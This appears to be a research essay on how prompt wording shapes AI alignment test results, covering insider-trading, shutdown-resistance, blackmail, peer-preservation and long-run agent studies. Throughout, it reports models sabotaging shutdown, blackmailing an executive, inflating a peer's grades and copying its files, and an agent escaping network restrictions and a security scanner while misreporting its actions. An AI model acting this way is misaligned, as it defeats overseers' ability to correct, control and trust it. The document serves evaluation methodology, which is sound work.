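| Expected gain | The stock will "skyrocket" | It "should jump significantly" | Makes the reward smaller |
| Name of the AI agent | Alpha | Gekko | Recalls the insider trader in the film *Wall Street* |

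Most of these changes make the trade more or less attractive, so even a trader with stable principles about risk and reward might decide differently. The new name could matter even more if the prompt helps select the character the model plays, since Gordon Gekko is famous for this crime. If the violation rate changes after this rewrite, the cause could be the phrasing, the incentive or the character, and this test can't be used to tell which.

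Henselmans and Prinzhorn found that changes to wording and grammar had the largest effects, and concluded that the models match linguistic cues instead of applying stable ethical reasoning. Llama does seem to lack stable ethical reasoning, at least in this scenario, because no ethical principle distinguishes Meridian Partners from Phoenix Asset Management. But wording changes could also most easily have altered the meaning by accident, so their larger effect doesn't show that models are more sensitive to grammar than to names.

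### When the published version is the unusual one

A follow-up by the same group, *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, used 200 variants of the scenario in four groups of 50: much shorter than the original, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. Each variant was run 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade. Llama 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs with the published text but in 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it in 0% of runs with the much shorter versions and about 30% with the slightly shorter ones.

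The researchers suspect that the published scenario entered the training data and that models learned to imitate the misconduct in it. The original publication included a marker string meant to keep the text out of training sets, and the follow-up did not establish the cause.

Length is a plausible alternative explanation. A version half as long has to leave something out, and if it leaves out some of the pressure on the company, models would probably make fewer illegal trades. Rates of illegal trading were also high for other versions of about the same length as the original, which a model couldn't have memorised word for word. A better test would compare the published text with new versions of the same length that contain the same facts.

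Whatever the cause, a tester would have concluded that Llama 3.3 usually breaks the law if they had used only the published text, and that it almost never does if they had used only the short versions. The group recommends that testers use sets of equivalent prompts and keep them private.

### Building a set of equivalent scenarios

The general procedure for comparing wordings also applies to scenarios, but scenarios contain more facts that a rewrite can accidentally change. The rewrite must preserve the possible gain, the chance of discovery, the pressure on the model and its available actions, and someone should check any new names for associations.

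In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) vetted their rewrites much more strictly. Their test, ProtectionBench, measures whether a model would deal first with a person or animal at little risk or with an object about to be damaged. In one of its 285 prompts, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in beside it.

Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote one new version of each prompt. The researchers told it to keep the setting, the numbers, the event and the order of the two actions, and not to add hazards, moral rules or a third option. Two other models then independently compared each version with the original, judging whether it had the same meaning, kept the constraints of the task, read naturally and changed the wording substantially. The researchers dropped any version that either model rejected on any of these points,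 which left 262. They also read 50 of the rewrites and found no changes of meaning. The Gekko rewrite would probably have failed this check.

A tester should also decide in advance what result will count as robust, since one awkward paraphrase is easy to explain away afterwards. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) sets such a rule in a study of models that have an incentive to misreport what they see. One small model had fully complied with the incentive in all 120 scenes when they were presented as text, but in only 87 when they were presented as images. Because this gap might depend on a single sentence about the payoff, the researchers planned 2,400 trials with five paraphrases of that sentence. They would call the gap robust only if its average was reliably above zero and at least four of the five paraphrases showed it individually.

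*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared how much a model's manipulation depended on incentives, on the difficulty of the task and on instructions that ranged from prohibiting manipulation to permitting it. The researchers also wrote two new wordings for each instruction and checked that none of them mentioned rewards or penalties. The results met all three criteria set in advance, but one criterion was too lenient, because it would have allowed the effect of the instructions to be four times as large under one wording as under another. The actual results were far more consistent. In a bargaining task, the effect was 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 under the three wordings.

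### Paraphrases that made little difference

ProtectionBench is the main evidence that careful rewording may not matter much. Li and colleagues ran the 262 accepted rewrites four times each on four models and compared the replies with those to the original prompts. The table shows how often each model chose to deal with the person or animal first. Jev 1.13 returns a choice between options instead of writing text.

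| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.6% | −1.0 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

Every interval includes zero, so the study found no statistically reliable shift. The researchers say this result applies only to the rewrites they tested and doesn't establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect. The intervals are also wide enough that GLM's rate could have risen by half its original value, and Jev's could have fallen by 22 points, without the study detecting either change.

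The choice of models may also have helped. The four did not include MiniMax M3 or Qwen3.5-27B, whose choices were the most evenly divided on the full set of prompts, at 44% and 47%. The same small influence changes a rate near 50% about twice as much as a rate near 15%.

This result may be consistent with the insider-trading test, because the two studies report different statistics. Henselmans and Prinzhorn compared the most extreme of 36 versions of one scenario. ProtectionBench averages over 262 prompts with one new version each, so increases on some prompts cancel decreases on others. If every rewrite moved its prompt's rate by 20 points, up or down at random, the average would typically move by only about 1.2 points (20/√262). The prompts belong to 34 families of similar scenes, and if all the prompts in a family moved together, the average would still typically move by only about 3.4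 points (20/√34). ProtectionBench could therefore have a stable average even if the rates for many of its prompts were unstable.

GLM chose the person or animal at least once in four runs for 105 of the 262 prompts (40.08%), both before and after rewording. These totals don't show whether they were the same 105 prompts both times.

Both results support using many scenarios. An average over hundreds of them can describe a model's general tendency quite well, while a rate from one scenario may mostly reflect its wording. ProtectionBench measures priorities in harmless situations and treats neither choice as morally wrong. Models might be more or less sensitive to wording when one option is a crime.

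*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested preferences between countries and compared the effect of rewording the prompt with that of a bigger change, moving the model to a different supposed work setting. Changing the setting significantly altered the model's decisions in 37% of comparisons, while rewording did so in 10%. At the usual significance threshold, about 5% of comparisons would show a significant change by chance alone.

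The paper's description of rewording as "incidental noise" compared with the setting seems too dismissive. On another measure, based on how the countries ranked, rewording had a significant effect on 34% of the combinations of country and trait, compared with 76% for the setting. The number of significant effects of the setting also rose from 22 to 31 out of 60 under the second wording. The main finding held under both wordings, but its apparent strength changed. The study tried only one alternative wording.

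### Moral dilemmas in sixteen forms

The effect of rewording was much larger in tests of older models on moral dilemmas. Takemoto had asked models which group of people a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail, and reported that their answers mostly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Oh and Demberg repeated the study with 50,000 dilemmas and got nearly identical results from Llama 2 7B chat. When they relabelled the two cases as "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of that model's apparent preferences reversed.

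Oh and Demberg traced part of the problem to how the original study had generated its dilemmas. Among those that set a larger group against a smaller one, Case 1 saved the larger group in about three quarters of them. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to value saving more lives. They generated a balanced set and presented each dilemma in 16 forms, which differed in the labels, the order of the options, the separators and a few phrases.

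Llama 3.1 70B chose the same option in all 16 forms for only 12.6% of the dilemmas, Llama 3 8B for 1.3%, and Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B for practically none. These figures include some sampling noise, because the models ran at temperature 0.6. Some forms also changed more than the layout. One asked which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving, and another told the model never to start its response with "I", which was meant to prevent refusals.

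Even so, the 70B model was far from choosing at random. On average, each of the other 15 forms changed its answer to about 21% of the dilemmas. If each form's changes had been independent of the others, only about 2% of the dilemmas would have kept the same answer in all 16 forms. In fact 12.6% did, which suggests that some dilemmas had much more stable answers than others. The model was most consistent when the choice was between more and fewer lives, or between humans and pets.

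Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally in dilemmas. A less sweeping explanation is that the models had only weak preferences, which small changes could reverse. When one option killed people and the other spared them, the models' accuracy was high across the prompt variations. A test made up of dilemmas where the choice is close will make any model with weak preferences look erratic, and it gives little evidence of how the model would behave when the right answer is clear.

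### A small survey of several alignment tests

In mid-2026, a group on a training course spent five days checking whether similar effects occur in other tests of model behaviour. They used two existing tests, MASK for honesty and APE for attempts to persuade people, and wrote a third for sycophancy. The group used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of each prompt, from typos and layout changes to changes in tone and framing. They tested the variations on 14 models of widely different ability.

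They expected larger models to be less sensitive to rewording and deeper changes to have larger effects than typos, but found no clear sign of either. In the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' responses varied more between wordings than between repeated runs of the same prompt. This difference was less clear for honesty and persuasion. Presenting the request as hypothetical had the most consistent effect. It increased sycophancy, especially in weaker models.

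The group described their data as noisy, which was almost unavoidable with such small samples. They used two prompts for each of the existing tests and three for sycophancy, and ran each original 20 times but each variation only four times. If a model lies half the time, the rate from four runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of typos or model size. The clearest result came from making requests hypothetical, but this also changes what the user is asking, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

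### Prompts that stress the goal

While the researchers in these studies tried to keep the meaning the same, a Google DeepMind study from March 2026 removed part of it. Earlier experiments had found that models would resort to blackmail and other covert acts to avoid being shut down. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that the DeepMind team traced this behaviour largely to language in the prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its original goal. Without that language, the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The team also noted that businesses almost never write such prompts.

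Kahn gives no rates, so the size of the drop is hard to compare with other results. The finding also doesn't seem to cover every kind of scheming. Dawn Song, who led experiments at Berkeley on models that protect other models from shutdown, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the goal.

In a larger experiment, *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), agents also schemed much more often when the prompt gave them an explicit long-term goal. They schemed in 74% to 81% of runs with such a goal, compared with 22% to 32% when the prompt contained no such goal and no added pressure. These rates don't estimate how often agents scheme in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed. Their prompts gave the agent a second goal besides its task, whereas the language that DeepMind removed had emphasised a goal the user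 had already set.

### Whether the prompt created the behaviour or revealed it

The prompts may have created the behaviour in the DeepMind result, in which case the experiments mostly measured obedience to an unusual instruction. A user who writes that the goal matters above everything is telling the model which demand to put first when two conflict. A model that then resists shutdown may be following its best guess at what the user wants.

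The other reading is that the prompts revealed what the model does under pressure. An instruction that stresses a goal doesn't mention blackmail, so the model had to come up with that itself, and it could have objected or asked for guidance instead. Real users can also apply pressure, intentionally or not.

Both readings can be true of the same result. In the insider-trading test, wording explains why Llama 3.3's rate of illegal trades varied so much, but it doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 almost never traded illegally when given the same wordings.

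In the ProtectionBench study, Li and colleagues stopped models partway through their reasoning, inserted a sentence and let them continue. Qwen3.5-27B chose the person or animal in 57% of continuations after a neutral sentence and in 86% after one that put protecting the living being before property. A reminder of the physical facts, with the same number of tokens, gave 52%, so the content of the sentence mattered, not just the interruption.

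But the model also wrote such rules on its own. When the researchers replaced these with neutral sentences, the rate fell from 83% to 68%, and paraphrasing the rules didn't produce the same drop. So besides creating a behaviour or revealing it unchanged, an inserted sentence can strengthen a tendency the model already has.

A tester can examine the dispute by varying the strength of the emphasis. One version of the scenario might have none, another might include "Please make sure this gets done", and a third might state that nothing else matters. Each would need several paraphrases and a control that puts equal emphasis on something irrelevant, such as the format of the report. If only the most extreme version leads to blackmail, the prompt is close to giving permission, and the first reading is more convincing. If a polite reminder is enough, the same trigger is likely to occur in ordinary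 use.

How rare the trigger is also matters, but behaviour with a rare trigger can still do harm. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks in which sabotage is possible, one prompt in 10,000 strongly stresses the goal, and the model sabotages half of the tasks with those prompts. That would be 500 cases of sabotage, even if the model never sabotaged any other task.

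## Telling obedience from a goal of the model's own

A model that sabotages its own shutdown may have a goal of staying on, or it may be trying to finish the task its user set, which it can't do once it is off. Both explanations predict the same act, so repeating one prompt can't tell them apart. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, and Google DeepMind have each tried to distinguish them by changing the prompt, but they disagree about what the results mean.

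### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade gives a model some simple maths problems on a computer that the model controls by typing commands. One command fetches the next problem, and the model submits all its answers at the end. After a few problems, the model receives a message that fetching the next one will shut down the computer. The model can fetch it anyway and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

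*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Several of the models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown to finish their task. Some did so even when the prompt explicitly told them not to interfere, in up to 97% of runs (95% interval 96% to 98%). That was the highest rate in the study, and the models differed a great deal.

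In July 2025, Palisade published results for four versions of the shutdown instruction. All four told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task, and the strongest added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Stronger, clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often sabotaged the shutdown. Codex-mini, a model for programming, did so in 47% of runs in one of these tests.

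Moving the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt consistently made models less likely to obey it, even though OpenAI trains its models to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's. If a model resisted because it ranked the shutdown instruction below its task, the move should have made it more likely to obey. Palisade had no explanation for this result.

OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from customers, so Palisade asked the models afterwards what they had done and why. Many admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. Some claimed to have followed an instruction to override the shutdown, although the prompt contained the opposite instruction. When the instruction was in the user's message, models often said they had ignored it in favour of the developer's higher-ranking instructions. But the same model resisted even more when the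 developer's instructions told it to allow the shutdown, so this explanation was probably made up.

### DeepMind's clearer instruction

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the task was unfinished, the model counted as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the shutdown message.

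| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the model itself will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

In the first version, nobody had told Gemini to allow a shutdown, so its low rate of immediate compliance, about 7%, doesn't show that it defied an order. It often tried to submit its answers early or save its results. Adding the warning raised the rate to 84%. In the runs where Gemini still did something else, its reasoning mentioned a need to finish the task or at least keep its progress.

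The third version also included an instruction to keep asking for problems. In some earlier runs, Gemini had stopped issuing commands because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore reflects two clarifications, one about priorities and one about which action counted as compliance.

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The researchers also tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that had resisted shutdown in Palisade's tests. Neither attempted to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs of each version.

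Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. The researchers had Gemini classify the reasoning from runs where it did not comply immediately, and people checked a sample of the labels. Questions about whether the message belonged to the real challenge appeared in 33% of these runs without the advance warning and in 89% with it.

That increase is misleading, because the warned version had far fewer non-compliant runs. Non-compliant runs with a suspicion of this kind fell from about 31% to 14% of all runs, while those without one fell from about 62% to 2%. Once the prompt told Gemini to allow a shutdown, nearly all the remaining failures involved doubts about what the test really required.

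One of the researchers compared the set-up to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game early may well think the announcement is part of the game. A commenter in the online discussion compared it to a maths quiz in which you are told to let go of your pen if anybody tries to take it. Given that instruction, you wouldn't hide the pen. The quiz seems closer to the warned version, where the prompt had already said what to do. Gemini still did something else in 16% of those runs.

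### Two measures and two sets of prompts

The two teams' rates can't be compared directly, because Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Suppose that in 100 runs a model complies at once 84 times, looks around and then complies 10 times, and sabotages the shutdown 6 times. DeepMind would report 16% non-compliance and Palisade 6% resistance. In Palisade's July 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run that included an instruction to allow the shutdown, while DeepMind reported 84% compliance with a similar instruction in place.

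The prompts also differed. When the DeepMind team ran Palisade's clarified prompts in DeepMind's environment, they worked less well than the team's own prompts. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week project, describes the reverse test, which used prompts modelled on DeepMind's in Palisade's environment, with Palisade's measure of sabotage. In that test, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 runs with the DeepMind-style prompts. The 15% is somewhat below the 23.4% that Palisade had found with its prompt in 1,000 runs.

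Changing the wording can therefore remove this model's resistance even when the environment and the measure stay the same. But the project changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the statement of priorities.

Another reader of Palisade's results got a similar drop by describing the task as a scoring scheme. This reader suspected that, after so much training on automatically graded tasks, the models still behaved as if they were being graded. Under the new prompt, the models earned points for finishing the problems unless a shutdown warning arrived, after which only a shutdown earned points. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided the shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. The result for o3 is the most convincing, because the reader had adjusted the prompt while testing the other two.

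This suggests that training may have left some models with a strong habit of completing anything that looks like a scored task. Such a habit would be different from both confusion about the user's wishes and a goal of survival, and an instruction that is clear to a person might not override it. The evidence is far from decisive, because the scoring prompt also made the priorities explicit and explained how to submit answers, so DeepMind's explanation predicts the same improvement.

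### An argument about instrumental reasoning

The DeepMind researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance in this environment. They see the resistance as evidence of accident risk, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, and as only weak evidence that models pursue their own goals. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they say the models may have a mild preference for staying on.

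Critics accept the measurements but dispute this interpretation. Theorists call a goal instrumentally convergent if it helps with almost any other goal. Staying on is the standard example, since an agent that is off can't achieve anything. A model that resists shutdown to finish some sums has followed the reasoning these critics fear, and a prompt that overrides that reasoning doesn't remove it. One critic expected DeepMind's wording to stop a model from resisting shutdown but not from, say, reporting its user to the government, and no prompt can list every such act.

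A member of the DeepMind team answered by distinguishing two cases. A model may resist shutdown because it couldn't do a particular task while off, or it may try to preserve itself in any situation because of its training. In the first case the goal comes from the prompt, so a developer can add a rule that outranks it, such as never doing anything its creators would disapprove of if fully informed. The critic replied that a model could be dangerous without a lasting goal, because it could work out afresh in every session that staying on serves whatever it has to do.

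It therefore matters a lot whether a general rule works as well as one that names the unwanted act. DeepMind's successful prompt named shutdown explicitly. Another commenter doubted that just telling the model to obey the user's intent would remove the resistance. The DeepMind researcher agreed, because the model wouldn't know what the user intended in such a strange situation. If the general rule failed, that would support the critics' point about patches, but it wouldn't show that the model wanted to survive.

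The two sides also disagree about how training will shape models. Rohin Shah, who suggested the DeepMind investigation, said in a June 2026 interview that reinforcement learning then used tasks lasting at most a week. He thought it natural to expect models to learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop ambitious long-term goals. The critic expects instrumental reasoning to get stronger as companies train models on longer tasks. This disagreement is about later models, so tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 can't settle it.

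### What perfect compliance leaves open

A simple sum helps to show what a result of 100% excludes. Let $p$ be the probability that the model resists, $T$ the pull of the unfinished task, $S$ the pull of staying on for its own sake, and $I$ the pull of the instruction to allow the shutdown. As an illustration, suppose that

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=T+S-I .$$

If $p$ is below 0.3%, the left side is below about −5.8, which shows only that the instruction outweighs the other two pulls combined by at least 5.8 units. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task makes $T$ zero, so $I$ must exceed $S$ by that much. A model with $S=2$ and $I=9$ would resist in about 0.09% of runs, and a test of 1,000 runs would often find no resistance. So DeepMind's results count strongly against a survival drive that overrides clear instructions, but a weaker one could still affect the model's behaviour when the prompt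 doesn't mention shutdown.

The test in which Gemini would be wiped has the same problem. The researchers added this threat only to a prompt that already produced perfect compliance, so even a large change in the odds of compliance could have gone unnoticed, as with the near-zero rates in the insider-trading test.

Palisade took a prompt under which models already resisted shutdown some of the time and added a similar threat, that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again. Resistance increased substantially in every model tested. This may reflect some pull towards survival, but a dramatic sentence about permanent death also makes the prompt read more like a story, and Palisade thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional. A smaller change, replacing "yourself" with "the machine" in the instruction to allow shutdown, reduced resistance in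 o3 but not in the other models.

### Threats without an assigned goal

Unclear priorities are a weaker explanation for how models behaved in the scenarios from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), including the blackmail case with the executive's affair. The researchers varied two possible motives separately. Some versions gave the model a goal in its system prompt, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. Some included emails revealing that a new model would replace it later that day.

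When both motives were present, the blackmail rate was 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and 15% for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick didn't blackmail anyone until the researchers made a small addition to the prompt, which raised its rate to 12%. No model behaved harmfully when both motives were absent, but either one alone was enough to produce harmful acts.

In the versions with a threat but no assigned goal, the emails described the replacement as a better model with the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed the executive. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so removing them must be bad for it. Others doubted the emails' description of the new model or stated that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

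But leaving out an assigned goal doesn't make a prompt neutral. The scenario closed off honest alternatives, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. The system prompt also implied that the model already had goals, because it included an instruction to consider what the situation implied for "your ability to continue pursuing your goals". One critic wrote three more realistic versions without an assigned goal, in which a company planned to switch a product from Claude Opus 4 to OpenAI's o3. In 30 runs, Claude attempted blackmail only once but tried to undermine the decision in about half, often describing the switch as something like its own death. Changing the sentence about goals then produced very different results.

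One of the Anthropic researchers defended the experiments as proof that such situations exist. He argued that safety training should have stopped a model from blackmailing people even if it thought it was continuing a piece of fiction. That seems right as a criticism of the training, but the rates still don't measure how strongly a model wants to survive.

The puzzle explanation also fits these scenarios less well. When the researchers asked Claude to decide first whether it was in a test, it misbehaved more in the runs where it said the situation was real. If it had blackmailed people because it thought blackmail was the solution to a game, the opposite would be more likely. The comparison isn't controlled, since Claude sorted the runs itself, and whatever made some of them seem more real may also have affected its behaviour.

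A small later study repeated the scenarios on five newer models, with ten runs of each combination of model, scenario and goal. Warnings and threats of punishment did little to reduce harmful behaviour, but an explicit order of priorities helped, and more specific orders helped more. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never behaved harmfully, even with the original prompts. Gemini 3 Pro behaved harmfully most often and treated the scenarios as puzzles, but its rate dropped significantly when the prompt told it not to rationalise harm. DeepMind's remedy seems to help in a test it wasn't designed for, although the order of priorities didn't bring the overall rate to zero.

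### Protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models would protect another model from shutdown, a goal that no prompt assigned. The tested model had to grade the other model's work or manage the server that held its files, and doing this honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The tested model could learn about their past work together from a company document or a memory note. All eight models sometimes protected the other model by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown or copying the model to a different server, at rates of up to 99%.

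Goal-stressing language can't explain the misbehavior, because the prompts contained none. The model is also unlikely to have overlooked the instructions. In *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, Kimi K2.5's reasoning in 99% of its misbehaving runs included both an acknowledgment of the conflict with the instructions and a reason for going against them.

But the context still had a strong influence. The record of past work gave the relationship a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, and models protected trusted partners more. Models also resisted their own shutdown more when another model was present. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs with a partner and 1% without one. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found increases from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. If the models had a drive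 to survive that held in every context, they would have resisted shutdown more often when alone. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning in the original study mentioned that its partner would "lose its partner", which suggests that the relationship in the prompt was at least part of the motive.

The replication covered five of the models, with 50 runs per condition. It confirmed that protection usually increased with trust, but not the size of the effect. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged set-up and also got different results, so Google may have altered the model.

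The replication then replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The rate of protection didn't differ significantly between the human and the model. With 50 runs of each version and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate preference for AI systems. Still, the result fits a character loyal to its colleagues or an overly broad rule against causing harm better than it fits solidarity among AI systems.

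Like a loyal but honest colleague, Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. Most of the other models acted covertly. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that she didn't know why the same prompts led to such different behavior.

Measuring only one form of the behaviour can also give the false impression that training has mostly solved the problem. The replication tested OLMo 3 7B after each of three stages of post-training. The rates for four kinds of misbehaviour added up to similar totals at each stage, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 points. But copying the other model's files fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving honestly only under supervision rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

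### Agents that went beyond their instructions

A model can go beyond its instructions during ordinary work, even when nothing threatens it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to beat a public record for training a small language model. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them through GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access and then submitted its results on GitHub.

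The model got the idea from a conflict between the two sets of instructions. But the word "only" settled which set to follow, and conflicting instructions don't give a model permission to break through a security barrier. OpenAI says earlier models gave up on the submission when they couldn't get out. This model therefore seems to have succeeded because it was more persistent, rather than because its prompt was less clear.

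In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it found a way around the scanner and said so in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. The model is therefore unlikely to have misunderstood the barrier. There is also little sign of a hidden agenda, since it told the user what it was doing and was still pursuing the user's task.

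Some violations in long runs may occur because the model forgets its instructions, rather than because it has a goal of its own. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, and that training them to remember kept the new model aligned for longer. A tester who finds a violation after several hours can check for forgetting by repeating the instruction partway through the run and seeing whether the violations stop. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows the whole run. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

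OpenAI had not solved the problem by September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company dropped a planned October launch because the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. The model also sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles.

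This trade-off fits the idea that training can strengthen a habit of finishing tasks even when that conflicts with other instructions. The inaccurate reports are harder to explain that way, though a model trained to appear successful might produce them without any further aim. Neither article gives rates or prompts, so outsiders can't yet check whether the model would have obeyed clearer limits.

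### A procedure for separating the explanations

Suppose an agent is sorting a company's files, gets a message to stop, and carries on. To distinguish hesitation from sabotage, the tester should rebuild the situation in an isolated copy of the system and record in every run whether the agent stopped at once and whether it ever acted to prevent the stop.

The first change is to state the priorities in the prompt. One version includes a rule that a message to stop outranks the sorting, and explains what stopping involves. Another has only a general rule, such as putting the user's control of the system before any task. If both versions work, the agent was probably unsure what the user wanted. If only the specific version works, the prompt has fixed this case, but similar problems may appear elsewhere.

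Next, the tester removes the conflict by sending the message after the agent has sorted the last file. An agent that was protecting its task no longer has a reason to resist. If it still resists, the tester should look for another task in the prompt before concluding that the agent has its own goal of staying on.

The tester can then add that the company will delete the agent after it stops. The original prompt should produce resistance in perhaps 20% to 80% of runs, so that a change in the rate can be seen. A control version should be equally dramatic but threaten something else, such as an old printer driver. If both threats increase resistance by the same amount, the dramatic wording is a better explanation than a goal of surviving.

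To test whether the agent has processed the instruction, researchers can put it in the system prompt, in the user's message, or just before the message telling the agent to stop, and compare the results. Large differences between these positions suggest a problem with how the model reads or ranks instructions. They don't rule out a goal of the model's own, since the models Palisade tested resisted to some extent wherever the instruction was.

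Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards, but it can also be misleading, so the tester should treat it as a source of hypotheses. If the reasoning often suggests that the message may be a trick, the tester can send the message from the user's usual account. If it mentions unsaved work, the tester can save the work automatically. In each case, the tester can then see whether the agent resists less.

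Finally, the tester repeats the versions on other models with the same wording, because a prompt that stops one agent may have been tuned to that agent's quirks. If several models resist under the same conditions, the scenario probably causes the resistance. A goal of the model's own becomes a serious explanation if only one model resists, it does so when priorities are clear and no task is unfinished, and it responds more strongly to its own deletion than to the printer driver's.
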